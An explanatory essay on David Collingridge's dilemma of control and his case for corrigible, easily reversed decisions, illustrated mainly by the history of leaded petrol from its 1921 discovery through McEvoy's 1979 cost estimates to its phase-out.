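# David Collingridge's cases of entrenched technology and his call for corrigible decisions

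## Collingridge's dilemma of control and the terms he used

David Collingridge (1945–2005) was a British scholar of technology policy at Aston University's Technology Policy Unit in Birmingham. He is known mainly for the "Collingridge dilemma", which he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know what harm it will do; by the time they know, change has become slow and costly. He set out this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and concluded that, since people will make mistakes about technology, they should prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light early and cost little to undo. He called such decisions corrigible, an old word for correctable. AI researchers now use the word to describe a system that accepts correction or shutdown by its makers. Collingridge developed his argument through real cases, including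 leaded petrol, nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle.

His working life as a researcher was short. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, date it from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. Four books carry the main line of thought:

- *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) has the dilemma, the remedy and most of the vocabulary.
- *Critical Decision Making* (1982) develops the theory of decision behind them.
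- *Technology in the Policy Process* (1983) applies the theory to nuclear power.
- *The Management of Scale* (1992) extends it to large projects and the large organisations that run them.

Wellcome Collection's page *David Collingridge* also lists two books he co-wrote: *Technology and Survival* (1977), with Ernest Braun, and *Science Speaks to Power* (1986), with Colin Reeve, on experts' role in policymaking. Later writers on "responsible innovation", a movement in research policy to get scientists and funders to consider social consequences early, often cite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that few of them discuss the rest of his work, which was mostly about how to avoid the dilemma.

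### The dilemma and the motor car of 1908

According to Collingridge, to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them and be able to change it accordingly. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. In the early years there is too little evidence of harm to warrant control, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996) quotes these words from Collingridge's 1980 book in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*.

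Collingridge used the motor car as an example. In 1908, he argued, it would have been easy to change the car's design and how people used it, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol, the drain on oil reserves or the changes in how people live. By 1980 these effects were well known, but hardly anyone could do much about them quickly. He called these two problems the "prediction horn" and the "control horn" of the dilemma.

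The British parliamentary record for that year supports his view that the car was still open to control. In July 1908, according to Hansard (1908), one member of the Commons asked the government to consider warning manufacturers that after a certain day it would register no car capable of more than twenty miles an hour. Another, Harold Cox, suggested banning from the public highway any vehicle capable of more than fifteen on level ground. Nine days later, also in Hansard, a speaker in the Lords discussed the three remedies that a Royal Commission had proposed: alter the car, treat the roads, or regulate speed. These men were worried about dust and damage to the road surface. They could not have raised the issue of lead, because nobody yet added it to petrol.

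So some harms were visible in 1908, and people had remedies for them. The example works because the harms that came to matter most were different ones. It is less clear how far the example generalises. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that Collingridge drew mainly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s: nuclear power, the main sources of air and water pollution, and the longer history of the car. Industrial democracies have since had considerable success in limiting environmental and safety risks, which the dilemma in its starkest form would rule out. The article explains this success by arguing that a new technology need not bring a new kind of harm. A new factory process still burns fuel and leaves waste, and chemists know a good deal about what happens to both. Regulators act late in such cases, after millions of dirty cars are on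 the road, but they do eventually limit the harm.

Croy makes a similar point with the electric car of 1990, whose consequences people could forecast far better than those of the petrol car in 1908. Collingridge gave no test for when a technology counts as new. Liebert and Schmidt (2010) note in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* that he also wasn't very specific about what "early" and "late" mean.

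Despite these criticisms, the dilemma still holds as a tendency, and it is strongest where the harm occurs through a mechanism that nobody has studied. Collingridge would not have objected much to this, because he never thought the dilemma insurmountable. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes the same point against the usual pessimistic citations of him. He stated the dilemma to show which of its two halves was worth working on.

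### Why he gave up on better forecasting

The obvious response to the dilemma is to forecast better, and by Collingridge's account most earlier attempts had tried to do so. Their chief tool was Bayesian decision theory, in which a decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each choice, gives each a probability, revises the probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the choice with the highest expected value. An insurer of bicycles does something similar. If thieves take one bicycle in fifty each year and a bicycle costs £500, the expected loss is £10 per bicycle per year, and the insurer can set a premium. Decision theorists call this a decision under risk because the insurer knows what can happen to a bicycle and roughly how often, but not which bicycles will be stolen.

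In a decision under ignorance, nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them. An analyst assessing the car in 1908 would have left leaded exhaust off the list, and careful estimates for the other outcomes would not have made up for the omission. Collingridge wrote, in a passage that Liebert and Schmidt quote, that the future course of a technology "depends upon a whole bundle of unknown factors". Croy observes that he used "ignorance" in two ways. In formal decision theory, it meant that the list of future states is incomplete. When he wrote about actual technologies, it meant something weaker, that people cannot predict the consequences well enough to justify controlling them. Ignorance in the weaker sense is enough for the dilemma, and it comes in degrees, which Collingridge's more sweeping statements tend to hide.

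Collingridge drew on the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that no number of agreeing observations can prove a scientific theory true, but a single clear failure can refute it, so science advances by looking for failures. Collingridge applied this idea to decisions. No one can prove a decision right when making it, because the facts that would settle the matter lie in the future. People can only find out later that it was wrong, and they will find out sooner if they look for errors.

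Collingridge contrasted this with what he called the justificationist view, that a decision is rational only so far as the people making it can justify it. David Sanford Horner, who takes up this part of his work, describes the difficulty as a paradox, because full information is only ever about the past, while choices are about the future. Genus and Stirling describe how, in practice, the demand for full justification also pushes officials to play down what they do not know. An official who must show that a project is right before it starts has little reason to draw attention to doubts about it.

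Once decisions are open to refutation in this way, making them includes watching their effects. Collingridge called this monitoring, which he described (as quoted by Croy) as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". It differs from ordinary evaluation, in which people check whether a scheme is meeting its targets. Someone monitoring the motor car would have had to look beyond its speed, price and reliability to effects that no one had designed it to have.

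Popper gave a reason to expect error but said little about how a government department should deal with it. Collingridge turned for that to Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist whose 1959 article "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" defended making policy in small steps. Lindblom rejected the ideal that Collingridge called synoptic rationality, in which planners survey all the options and all their consequences before choosing the best. Lindblom said that governments cannot do this and do better not to try. He thought they should make small changes to existing policy, which may still add up to large ones. He also thought they should let the groups that a policy affects press their own interests and adjust to one another, because people hurt by a policy will usually notice before a central planner does.

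In *The Management of Scale*, as Genus and Stirling report, Collingridge wrote that learning by trial and error needs co-ordination between groups that share power and each hold a veto. But he added that muddling through works only if the steps can be small, and nobody can test a dam by building a tenth of it. He concluded that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. His argument implies that only some technologies allow the kind of politics in which people can catch mistakes.

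### Error cost, control cost and response time

Most of Collingridge's terms describe what happens after a decision has turned out wrong. He applied them to power stations and petrol, but a household example is enough to show what they mean.

A family moves into an old house and has to heat it before knowing which rooms it will live in. It can lay hot-water pipes in a concrete floor downstairs or buy plug-in electric heaters. If it chooses to heat the downstairs and realises after two months that everyone spends the evenings upstairs, it has been spending £60 a month to warm empty rooms.

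The **error cost** is what a mistaken decision costs until it is corrected, here £60 for each month the heat stays in the wrong place. The **control cost** is what it costs to apply the remedy once the mistake is found. This is almost nothing for the heaters, which the family can carry upstairs, but might be £6,000 for the concrete floor, which would need to be replaced by radiators and new pipework. The **response time** is how long the remedy takes to work. The heaters take an evening and the radiators perhaps four months, most of it spent waiting for a plumber.

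If a mistake costs *e* a month, takes *d* months to discover and *r* months to put right, and the remedy costs *k*, the total cost is *e* × (*d* + *r*) + *k*. The family made the same mistake with the heaters and the floor and noticed it equally fast, but the total was £120 for the heaters (£60 × 2) and £6,360 for the floor (£60 × 6 + £6,000).

A **corrigible decision** is one for which every part of that sum is small. By Collingridge's definition, its mistakes are found quickly and cheaply, do little damage in the meantime, and take little time or money to correct. The definition does not depend on whether the decision is likely to be correct, so the family's choice of heaters can be corrigible even though the family was just as wrong about where it would sit in the evenings.

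**Entrenchment** is the rise in a technology's control cost over time. The family with the heated floor lays tiles over it, fits a kitchen on the tiles, and blocks up the fireplaces it no longer needs. The pipes have not changed, but to replace them the family must now take out the kitchen too. On a larger scale, other technologies and institutions adjust to a technology until changing it means changing them as well. Liebert and Schmidt compare an entrenched technology to a train on its track. A decade later, economists arrived at a related idea, which they called "lock-in". Entrenchment explains why the second half of the dilemma gets worse with time. It can happen without anyone intending it, through a series of decisions that were each sensible when made.

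### Three rules that come to the same thing

Collingridge drew three rules for deciding under ignorance from these terms: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. He regarded them as equivalent descriptions of one policy. The family that buys heaters can correct its mistake in an evening. It can also adjust its heating from week to week as the weather and the family's habits change, and it can still lay pipes next year, when it knows the house better. If it had laid the pipes first, it could not have gone back to heaters without losing the money spent on the floor.

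Collingridge bases the rule about control on a model in *Critical Decision Making*. A controller steers a system through surroundings that nobody can predict. The controller receives signals about the system's behaviour and adjusts it, but each adjustment takes time to act. A controller who must choose between two such systems in advance cannot use their future pay-offs as a guide, because these depend on the surroundings. The controller can know, however, how fast each system responds to an adjustment and how much it loses while off course. In the passage that Croy quotes, flexibility "is thus to be judged from the system itself".

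If this claim holds, people can compare technologies for flexibility in the early years, when they cannot compare them for harm. The remedy then requires no knowledge that the dilemma rules out. The family can see that concrete is harder to move than a heater without knowing how it will spend its evenings. Croy does not accept that this comparison is enough to choose by, and *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) warns that flexibility is no panacea.

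Genus and Stirling report that when no one can estimate the control cost beforehand, Collingridge's rule of thumb was to prefer options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less of the money already spent. He also valued technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and correct a wrong choice so quickly that it barely affects the final result.

Collingridge acknowledged that corrigibility usually costs money. Plug-in heaters use expensive electricity. If they cost £30 a month more to run than the heated floor, a family for whom the floor would have been the right choice pays an extra £3,600 over ten years for flexibility it never uses. His wording is inconsistent here. In a sentence that Croy quotes, he says that people usually have to pay for corrigibility with "high control costs", but his definition of corrigibility includes a low control cost.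 He seems to have meant the ongoing expense of being able to correct a mistake, rather than the expense of correcting one.

### Signs of an inflexible technology

Collingridge named four features of a system that indicate how flexible it is. Genus and Stirling report that he applied them to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries, and the space shuttle.

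The first is a long lead time, meaning a long interval between deciding to build something and its coming into use. During that time, nobody can learn from the technology's performance, and the circumstances that justified it keep changing. A family that orders a heated floor in spring has to wait until December to find out whether it chose well, but it could test a heater from a shop the same night.

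Unit size is how much capacity comes in one indivisible piece. The family can buy one heater, live with it for a week, and then decide about the next, but it has to buy the floor all at once. Large units require one big decision where there could have been several small ones, which removes the small steps that Lindblom's method depends on.

High capital intensity means that most of the money is spent at the start, before there is any benefit. If the family unplugs a heater, it stops paying for electricity, which was most of the cost, but it saves very little by abandoning the floor because it has already paid for it. Heavy early spending also distorts judgement, since a half-finished or disappointing project can look worth continuing merely because the remaining cost is small compared with what has already been spent.

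The last sign is dependence on special infrastructure, meaning supporting equipment that has little or no other use. The heated floor needs a boiler, a pump and a manifold of valves. If installing the floor was a mistake, so was installing this equipment, and the people who supply and maintain it gain an interest in keeping the floor.

These features are often the reasons for building big. Collingridge did not deny that a large plant may well produce more cheaply per unit than many small ones. As Genus and Stirling set out his argument, the same features impose diseconomies of scale in response time and control cost if the decision proves mistaken. Engineers' estimates normally include the savings but leave out the cost of a mistaken decision.

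### Competition, hedging and dogmatism

The four signs are properties of equipment. Collingridge also named obstacles that lie in the behaviour of the people around it.

Collingridge thought competition could narrow the choice of technologies. Once rival firms, states or blocs of states all take it for granted that a certain technology is the future, they compete to perfect it and stop looking at alternatives, so the range of options shrinks while activity increases. According to Genus and Stirling's summary, influential people also lose some of their capacity for criticism. In other cases, competition often produces variety, as economists usually expect.

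Another obstacle is the hedging circle, which he found in energy planning. Planners' generous forecasts of demand justify more supply, which then encourages the demand they forecast.

Collingridge wrote at length about dogmatism among experts, meaning the ways in which people committed to a technology shield it from criticism. This is easiest when scrutiny is light, secret, or carried out by people who are not free to take an independent view. In *The Management of Scale* he described technical experts as too optimistic, too narrowly technical, and serving the large organisations and governments that commission them. Administrative arrangements make the problem worse because some interests can pay for far more expertise than others, a handful of authorities may dominate a field, and secrecy rules keep important facts from critics.

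Collingridge expected experts to disagree, and saw nothing wrong with a scientist advocating a policy rather than staying neutral. In Popper's account of science, a theory earns its standing by surviving attack, and a stubborn author does no harm as long as others have the freedom and the means to attack the theory. Collingridge wanted technical advice to be tested in the same way, and he thought a single respected authority with no funded opponent was a worse sign than a public quarrel.

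## How leaded petrol became hard to remove, 1921 to 1979

Leaded petrol gave Collingridge his main example of entrenchment and his example of a scientific authority with no funded opponent. Oil companies began selling petrol with an added lead compound in 1923, to stop engines knocking. By the late 1970s most British cars needed it and British refineries relied on it, while some doctors suspected the lead was harming children. Collingridge wrote about entrenchment in a 1979 article, "The entrenchment of technology", and in the third chapter of *The Social Control of Technology*. He also supervised an Aston doctoral student, John McEvoy, who estimated what it would take to remove the lead.

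### Knock, octane and tetraethyl lead

In a petrol engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, a spark lights it, and a flame spreads across the cylinder. Knock occurs when the gas farthest from the spark gets so hot and compressed that it explodes before the flame arrives. McEvoy (1979), in *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, described it as a metallic ringing that drivers hear when they pull away or climb a hill. Knock wastes fuel and strains the engine. At motorway speeds, the driver can't hear it over the other noise, and it can end up making a hole in the piston.

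Engineers grade fuels by comparing them with mixtures of two hydrocarbons. Iso-octane resists knock very well and scores 100, while n-heptane knocks easily and scores 0. A petrol that knocks like a mixture of 92% iso-octane and 8% n-heptane has an octane number of 92.

A fuel's octane number limits how much an engine can compress it. An engine with a higher compression ratio gets more work out of each litre, but it also heats the mixture more and so knocks more easily. By McEvoy's figures, raising the ratio from 7:1 to 9.5:1 makes an engine about 10% more efficient but requires fuel rated about ten octane numbers higher.

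Tetraethyl lead is a liquid lead compound that dissolves in petrol and suppresses knock. In the 1970s it and a close relative, tetramethyl lead, added about six octane numbers to British four-star petrol. Burning lead leaves an oxide that would clog the engine, so the makers mixed in bromine and chlorine compounds to turn the oxide into salts that left with the exhaust. McEvoy estimated that about three quarters of the lead in the fuel came out of the exhaust pipe, and that this made up more than 90% of all the lead in the air.

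### Why General Motors chose lead

General Motors began looking for a cure for knock in 1916. Charles Kettering ran its research, and Thomas Midgley did much of the testing. Midgley found that iodine worked, decided that its colour was the reason, and tried dyes for three years without success. In 1919 aniline turned out to work too, so he dropped the theory and went through the periodic table. McEvoy credits him with about 143 antiknock agents. On 9 December 1921 the laboratory tested tetraethyl lead and found that a few grams per gallon were enough to stop knock.

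Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, a history based partly on company papers, found that Kettering and Midgley knew of several alternatives to lead. Petrol containing 10 to 20% ethanol resisted knock as well as leaded petrol did, and according to a 1925 US Commerce Department report, two dozen other industrial countries routinely used such blends. Benzene also worked. Midgley wrote in 1922 that engineers had known about alcohol and benzene "for some time". Ethanol blends remained available after leaded petrol went on sale. Kovarik (2007), in *Special motives*, describes one called Discol that British drivers could buy from the 1930s to the 1960s.

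Lead's advantages were its low price and the profit it promised. A penny's worth treated a gallon, and Midgley calculated in 1923 that General Motors could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Leaded petrol went on sale that February. The next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, in partnership with DuPont, a chemical company that owned part of General Motors. They named the product "Ethyl", leaving out the word "lead".

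Kovarik found another motive in a legal history that DuPont compiled in 1936. General Motors expected American oil to run short within about twenty-five years. If lead brought high-compression engines into general use, the company could switch them to alcohol when the oil ran out, because alcohol burns well at high compression. So some of those who introduced leaded petrol saw it as a stopgap. Then oil companies opened new fields in the late 1920s, and the switch to alcohol never happened.

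The lead additive first hurt the workers who made it. In late October 1924, men at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five of them died within days. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report on ignored warnings, count another 35 there with severe neurological symptoms and at least six deaths at the two other plants. Kovarik counts more deaths across the three plants, at least 19. DuPont engineers who had visited Bayway the month before had found its precautions "grossly inadequate". Midgley blamed the workers for not following instructions, and poured the additive over his hands in front of reporters to show it was safe. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol.

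The deaths proved that the concentrated additive was deadly, but not what the dilute lead in exhaust would do to people on the pavement. The US Bureau of Mines ran the only experiments on that question, and General Motors paid for them. According to Needleman and Gee, the Bureau had agreed to submit its drafts for the company's approval and to write "ethyl" in place of "lead". It exposed animals to exhaust and reported, just after the fifth Bayway death, that the results showed no sign of danger to the public. The dean of Harvard Medical School and others objected that the Bureau had used too few animals and exposed them too briefly. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard specialist in industrial poisons, pointed out that the cages were well ventilated and that the Bureau had not let the dust build up as it would in a street.

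### The conference of May 1925

On 20 May 1925 the US Public Health Service brought more than a hundred people from industry and public health to Washington. Kettering told them that alcohols and aromatic compounds such as benzene could stop knock, but that the industry could not treat most ordinary petrol this way. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called lead a "gift from heaven" that the industry should not give up because of a possible hazard. Hamilton urged the industry to find an alternative.

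Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, made the most accurate forecast. He had already turned down an offer from General Motors to study the additive because the company would not give him the independence he wanted. Needleman and Gee quote him as telling the conference that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

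The organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives, but at the last minute they decided that this was outside the conference's business. The meeting, which might have taken four or five days, ended after one. Kovarik considers the industry's claim that it had no alternative plainly false, and the private papers mostly support him. A few months later Howard wrote to Kettering that benzene blends were equal or superior to Standard's own leaded petrol, and that Standard's was too well established around Baltimore and Washington to replace. Kettering's public claim was narrower, though. It covered the whole national supply, and it is less certain that anyone could have made enough ethanol or benzene for that in 1925. Ford, a competitor of General Motors, said that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. At that price, the alcohol in a gallon of 10% blend would have cost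 one or two cents and replaced some petrol, so using lead instead probably saved little.

The Public Health Service appointed six medical experts, who had about seven months to investigate further. They reviewed a study of garage and filling-station workers in Ohio, which found some damage to red blood cells but no overt lead poisoning. They had no street measurements of the general public's exposure. One member relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine and half of the rest turned up in the oil. That left 15% for the exhaust, a fifth of the share that McEvoy later used. A new engine does retain lead for a while, but not indefinitely.

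In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban at that time. It acknowledged that it had studied few people for a short time, that wider use might create conditions unlike any it had seen, and that small amounts of stored lead might in time cause chronic disease. It asked for the investigation to continue, which Collingridge would have called a request for monitoring, and one member also wanted the search for less poisonous additives to go on. According to Kovarik, nobody acted on either recommendation, and independent research stalled for about forty years.

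### How engines and refineries came to depend on lead

In 1924 a city could ban leaded petrol because hardly any engine needed it. Over the next half-century a ban became harder, mostly because engines changed. With cheap octane available, designers raised compression ratios to get more power from a light engine. Those engines needed higher-octane fuel, and refiners added lead to supply it, which let designers raise the ratios further. McEvoy called this a positive feedback loop. By the 1970s most European engines had ratios between 9:1 and 11:1 and needed petrol of about 98 or 99 octane, while refineries normally produced petrol of between 91 and 95.

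Refiners also adapted to lead. A simple European refinery made petrol by blending butane, a light low-octane fraction and reformate, a high-octane product made by heating another fraction over a catalyst. Without lead, the refiner would have had to run that process harder to raise the reformate's octane number, getting less reformate from the same oil and burning more fuel. Some older plants could not have done this at all, and even newer ones might have lost up to half their throughput. Lead avoided these problems and let the refiner correct each batch at the end, whatever crude had come in and whichever grades were selling, so the refinery needed no spare blending plant.

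Leaded petrol usually performs better on the road than its laboratory octane rating suggests, an effect the industry called the lead road bonus. A refiner who removed the lead would therefore have needed to exceed the old octane number, not just match it. A car that ran well on 98-octane leaded petrol might have needed unleaded petrol of 100 to 102.

Lead also had an effect that nobody had planned: it coated the valve seats, the metal rings that the valves close against, and protected them from wear. As compression rose, the seats took heavier loads, and tests showed that cast-iron ones wore away quickly on unleaded petrol. Manufacturers could fit harder seats to new cars cheaply, but cars already on the road would have needed major engine work. About a third of the permitted amount of lead was enough to protect the seats in these older cars.

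Finally, British Standard 4040 set the octane quality of petrol and the most lead it could contain, so car makers could design for four-star fuel and count on any garage selling it. Drivers also switched to higher-octane petrol, with four- and five-star grades rising from 66% of British sales by weight in 1972 to 81% in 1978. Britain's dependence on lead was therefore still growing while the government considered what to do about it. During those years Germany cut its lead limit, the United States began to phase lead out, and British campaigners demanded a ban.

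Collingridge called this condition entrenchment. The lead itself was as easy to leave out in 1979 as in 1924, but car makers and refiners had adjusted to it and to each other. Genus and Stirling add that more knowledge does not end entrenchment, because by then people lack the ability to act on what they know. Collingridge advised people to keep examining entrenched technologies anyway, for as long as anyone can debate them.

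McEvoy's lead times show how the car and oil industries constrained each other. If cars stayed as they were, refiners would have to produce four-star unleaded petrol, and building the plant would take at least five years. If refineries stayed as they were, they could easily supply unleaded petrol of about two-star quality and would save the cost of the additive. But car makers would then need five years to design engines for it, and drivers would take another seven or eight to replace their old cars, so this route had a response time of about thirteen years.

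### McEvoy's estimates of 1979

McEvoy couldn't weigh the costs of removing lead against the benefits, because nobody knew how much harm the lead was doing. He described the evidence on low doses as barely circumstantial in most cases. But he thought waiting for proof might be a mistake, since damage to a child's brain could be permanent. So he treated the cost of control as an insurance premium and asked which policy bought the most protection for the money.

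He measured protection by the lead in the blood of a "standard man", an average adult male for whom physiologists had good data. In his model, each extra microgram (a millionth of a gram) of lead in a cubic metre of air adds 3.27 micrograms to every 100 millilitres of blood. He started with a normal amount of lead in food and 2 micrograms per cubic metre in the air, as near a motorway interchange in Birmingham. This gave a blood level of 17.03 micrograms per 100 millilitres. Removing all the lead from petrol would reduce the air level to 0.2 and the blood level to 11.14, a 34.6% drop in blood lead.

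He compared six options. Some reduced the lead in petrol from the 0.45 grams per litre then in use. Others kept that level and caught lead in the exhaust with a trap, a box of steel wool or metal mesh that replaced the silencer. He gave all costs as net present values, which turn a series of future payments into one sum. At his discount rate of 10%, a cost of $1 a year for ever counts as $10. The last column below divides the cost by the fall in blood lead.

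| Option | Fall in blood lead (µg per 100 ml) | Fall (%) | Cost (1976 $ million) | Cost per µg removed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all lead | 5.89 | 34.6 | at least 14,000 | at least 2,380 |
| Cut to 0.15 g per litre | 3.92 | 23 | 1,860–3,510 | 470–900 |
| Cut to 0.40 g per litre | 0.65 | 3.8 | 200–540 | 310–830 |
| Exhaust traps | 2.9–4.6 | 17–27 | 322–546 | 70–190 |
| 0.40 g per litre and traps | 3.4–4.8 | 20–28 | 524–1,087 | 110–320 |
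| 0.15 g per litre and traps | 5.0–5.5 | 29–32 | 2,180–4,050 | 400–810 |

On these numbers, removing all lead cost at least twelve times as much per unit as fitting traps. McEvoy thought no government was likely to choose it, since cutting lead to 0.15 grams and fitting traps would do almost as much for about a third of the cost.

Collingridge also liked traps because they fitted his preference for decisions that are easy to reverse. New refinery plant requires a large investment before it brings any benefit, and that money would be lost if lead later proved harmless or oil became too scarce. The existing exhaust industry could make traps with little new investment, and a government could simply stop requiring them. This reasoning is sound, but traps protect against only one of the two possible mistakes. If lead proved more harmful than people thought, a country with traps would still have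 its leaded petrol and high-compression engines, and the five or thirteen years would only then begin.

The $14,000 million estimate is also much less reliable than it looks. It consists of about $1,210 million for new plant, $4,450 million for running it, and $8,660 million for extra crude oil. The crude oil figure, about 60% of the total, depends on one assumption. McEvoy had found estimates that a cut to 0.15 grams "or less" would raise crude consumption by 3 to 8%. He assumed that removing all lead would raise it by 8% and applied this to all the crude oil that Britain used in 1976, which gave an extra 7.8 million tonnes a year. At 3% the total would have been about $8,900 million.

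He may also have applied the percentage to the wrong quantity. A graph he adapted from an engineering paper gives the extra crude as a percentage of the *petrol* made, and petrol was only about a sixth of the oil. On that basis, 8% would be about 1.35 million tonnes, costing $150 million a year instead of $866 million, and his total estimate would fall to about $7,200 million. His own figures for the cut to 0.15 grams suggest that this is closer to the truth. The refiners who supplied them put the extra production cost at $161 to $237 million a year, and an 8% rise in the whole country's crude would have cost about four times that.

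McEvoy warned that most of his data came from the lead and oil industries. The refiners' figures came from CONCAWE, their European association. He took the plant and running costs for lead-free petrol from a 1971 article by A. S. Hawkes, whom he thanked in 1979 as a member of Ethyl's Brussels office. The costs of traps came from Ethyl and from Associated Octel, the only British maker of lead additives. Both companies wanted traps because they could then go on selling lead.

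The only public source on traps was the government's Transport and Road Research Laboratory. In 1974 it found that a trap stopped only 18 to 41% of the lead, against roughly 50 to 70% for Octel's designs, and that a car used in town could blow out some of its stored lead when it reached a motorway. It also expected traps to cost more. McEvoy included the laboratory's efficiency figures in one of his averages but left out its costs as out of date. If both sets of figures go into his model, traps cost between about $330 million and $1,900 million per unit, and no longer have a clear advantage over a cut to 0.15 grams. Later traps may well have been better, but McEvoy's finding that traps were the best value depended on claims by the companies that gained from it.

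The model also had an omission that favoured leaving lead in petrol. It held the lead in food constant, so the only exhaust lead it counted was what a grown man breathes in. Exhaust lead also settles as dust, which small children swallow. McEvoy regretted leaving this out, but he had no good data for children. If dust mattered, every option in the table was worth more than he calculated.

### The Kehoe problem

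Data were scarce partly because a single scientist, Robert Kehoe, had dominated the subject since the 1920s. He was simultaneously professor of physiology at the University of Cincinnati, director of its Kettering Laboratory, and medical director of the Ethyl Corporation. Collingridge named the "Kehoe problem" after him. Genus and Stirling explain that it arises when one or a few experts dominate a field so thoroughly that their conclusions become its standards. In this case, the standard was an incorrect safe limit for lead.

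In Kovarik's summary, Kehoe argued that people absorb lead naturally, that the body can cope with it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. Kehoe had volunteers eat or breathe measured doses of lead for months and sometimes years, and he set the threshold at 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood for adults and 60 for children. Doctors used these figures to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980.

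The adult threshold marked the level at which a doctor could expect to see symptoms. It could not show that lower levels were harmless, since nobody had looked for effects without symptoms. McEvoy noted that Kehoe's work had centred on men in the lead industry, and that employers had already screened out those who were sensitive to lead. McEvoy added that nobody had thought until recently to question applying limits drawn from such men to the whole population.

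Kehoe's evidence that lead in the blood was natural had a similar fault. He tested villagers in rural Mexico, far from any factory, and found up to 15 micrograms of lead in their blood. City dwellers in Britain had 10 to 25. Kehoe concluded that the villagers' level must be natural and therefore safe, and that the slightly higher city level was no threat. Even on his own numbers, though, people fell ill at only about three times the top of the British range. McEvoy called this the narrowest safety margin of any substance so widespread.

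The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but stray lead from the air, water, clothes and even his own hair kept getting into his samples. Once he had built a laboratory clean enough to keep it out, he realised that earlier scientists had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level. In 1965 he wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere held about a thousand times its natural amount of lead. He put the natural level in human blood at about 0.2 micrograms, so Kehoe's villagers were not an unpolluted comparison.

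Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal. He thought it badly wrong and recommended publishing it so that others could "face and demolish" its conclusions. By Collingridge's standards, a stubborn defence made in the open was acceptable, but for forty years nobody with money and a laboratory had been in a position to challenge it. An official of the Public Health Service told Kovarik's sources that it was extremely unusual in medicine for one small group to do all the research on a subject. When Patterson challenged the defence of lead, he lost his research funding, and oil-industry members of his institute's board pressed for his dismissal.

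### Whether anyone was ignorant in 1925

Leaded petrol is an awkward example of Collingridge's dilemma, because there were warnings before it went on sale. In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the Public Health Service that lead dust would hang in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General then asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger, and mentioned that small daily doses of lead build up in the body. According to Needleman and Gee, Midgley replied that the company had thought about it seriously but had no experimental data. People can often foresee the harm when a familiar poison such as lead is put to a new use.

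In 1925 nobody knew how much lead would reach the air once nearly every car burned it, or what a small dose did to a child over several years. This is ignorance in Collingridge's weaker sense, since people could name the danger but could not say how large it was. The ignorance also lasted far longer than the dilemma suggests. In 1979, when lead was thoroughly entrenched, McEvoy was still writing of "gross ignorance", so the harm had not become plain by the time control became expensive.

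Much of this ignorance was avoidable. Scientists in the 1920s could have measured lead in street air and followed garage workers for ten years, and the committee of 1926 had asked for such studies. The companies that sold lead paid for most of the research that was done, and governments paid for very little. The early ignorance was therefore due in good part to who funded the research, although the dilemma presents such ignorance as a feature of technology itself.

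The two sides in 1925 also disagreed about the burden of proof. Henderson wanted proof of safety before leaded petrol went on general sale, while Howard wanted proof of harm before anyone gave it up. There was so little data that whichever side had to prove its case would lose. Collingridge's approach avoids this problem because people can judge how easily they could reverse each choice without first settling whether leaded petrol is harmful.

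The approach probably would not have helped in 1925, however. Leaded petrol was an excellent choice by Collingridge's four signs of inflexibility. The additive was used in doses of a few grams, refiners could start or stop using it almost at once, and it needed little capital and hardly any special equipment outside the factories that made it. Ethanol would have required distilleries and a supply of crops. Leaded petrol became inflexible later, as engine designers took advantage of the octane that lead provided. An analyst could have foreseen this only by asking what equipment others were likely to design around the additive, which could not be learned by studying the additive itself.

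## How leaded petrol was removed and what it cost

The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Britain ended its general sale in 2000. The removal took more than twenty years from the first American rules, which is about what Collingridge would have expected of an entrenched technology. But later estimates of its cost are far below McEvoy's 1979 forecast. Some of the gap comes from faults in the forecast. Much of the rest arose because car makers began building cars that could not use leaded petrol, for reasons that had little to do with lead poisoning.

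### Catalytic converters and the American rules

The removal of lead from American petrol began with efforts to reduce smog. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to reduce the hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides in exhaust. According to Needleman and Gee, General Motors announced that year that it would fit catalytic converters, which use platinum to turn exhaust into less harmful gases. Lead ruins the platinum, so a car with a converter needs unleaded petrol. General Motors had helped to found the Ethyl Corporation but sold its share in 1962, so it no longer had a stake in the lead additive.

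The new US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required garages to offer unleaded petrol from 1974. According to *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003), new cars needed unleaded petrol from the 1975 model year and had filler inlets that accepted only the nozzles of unleaded pumps. American manufacturers had also begun lowering compression ratios so that their cars could run on lower-octane petrol. McEvoy expected this slow route to take about thirteen years in Britain, and the United States was nine years into it when he finished his thesis.

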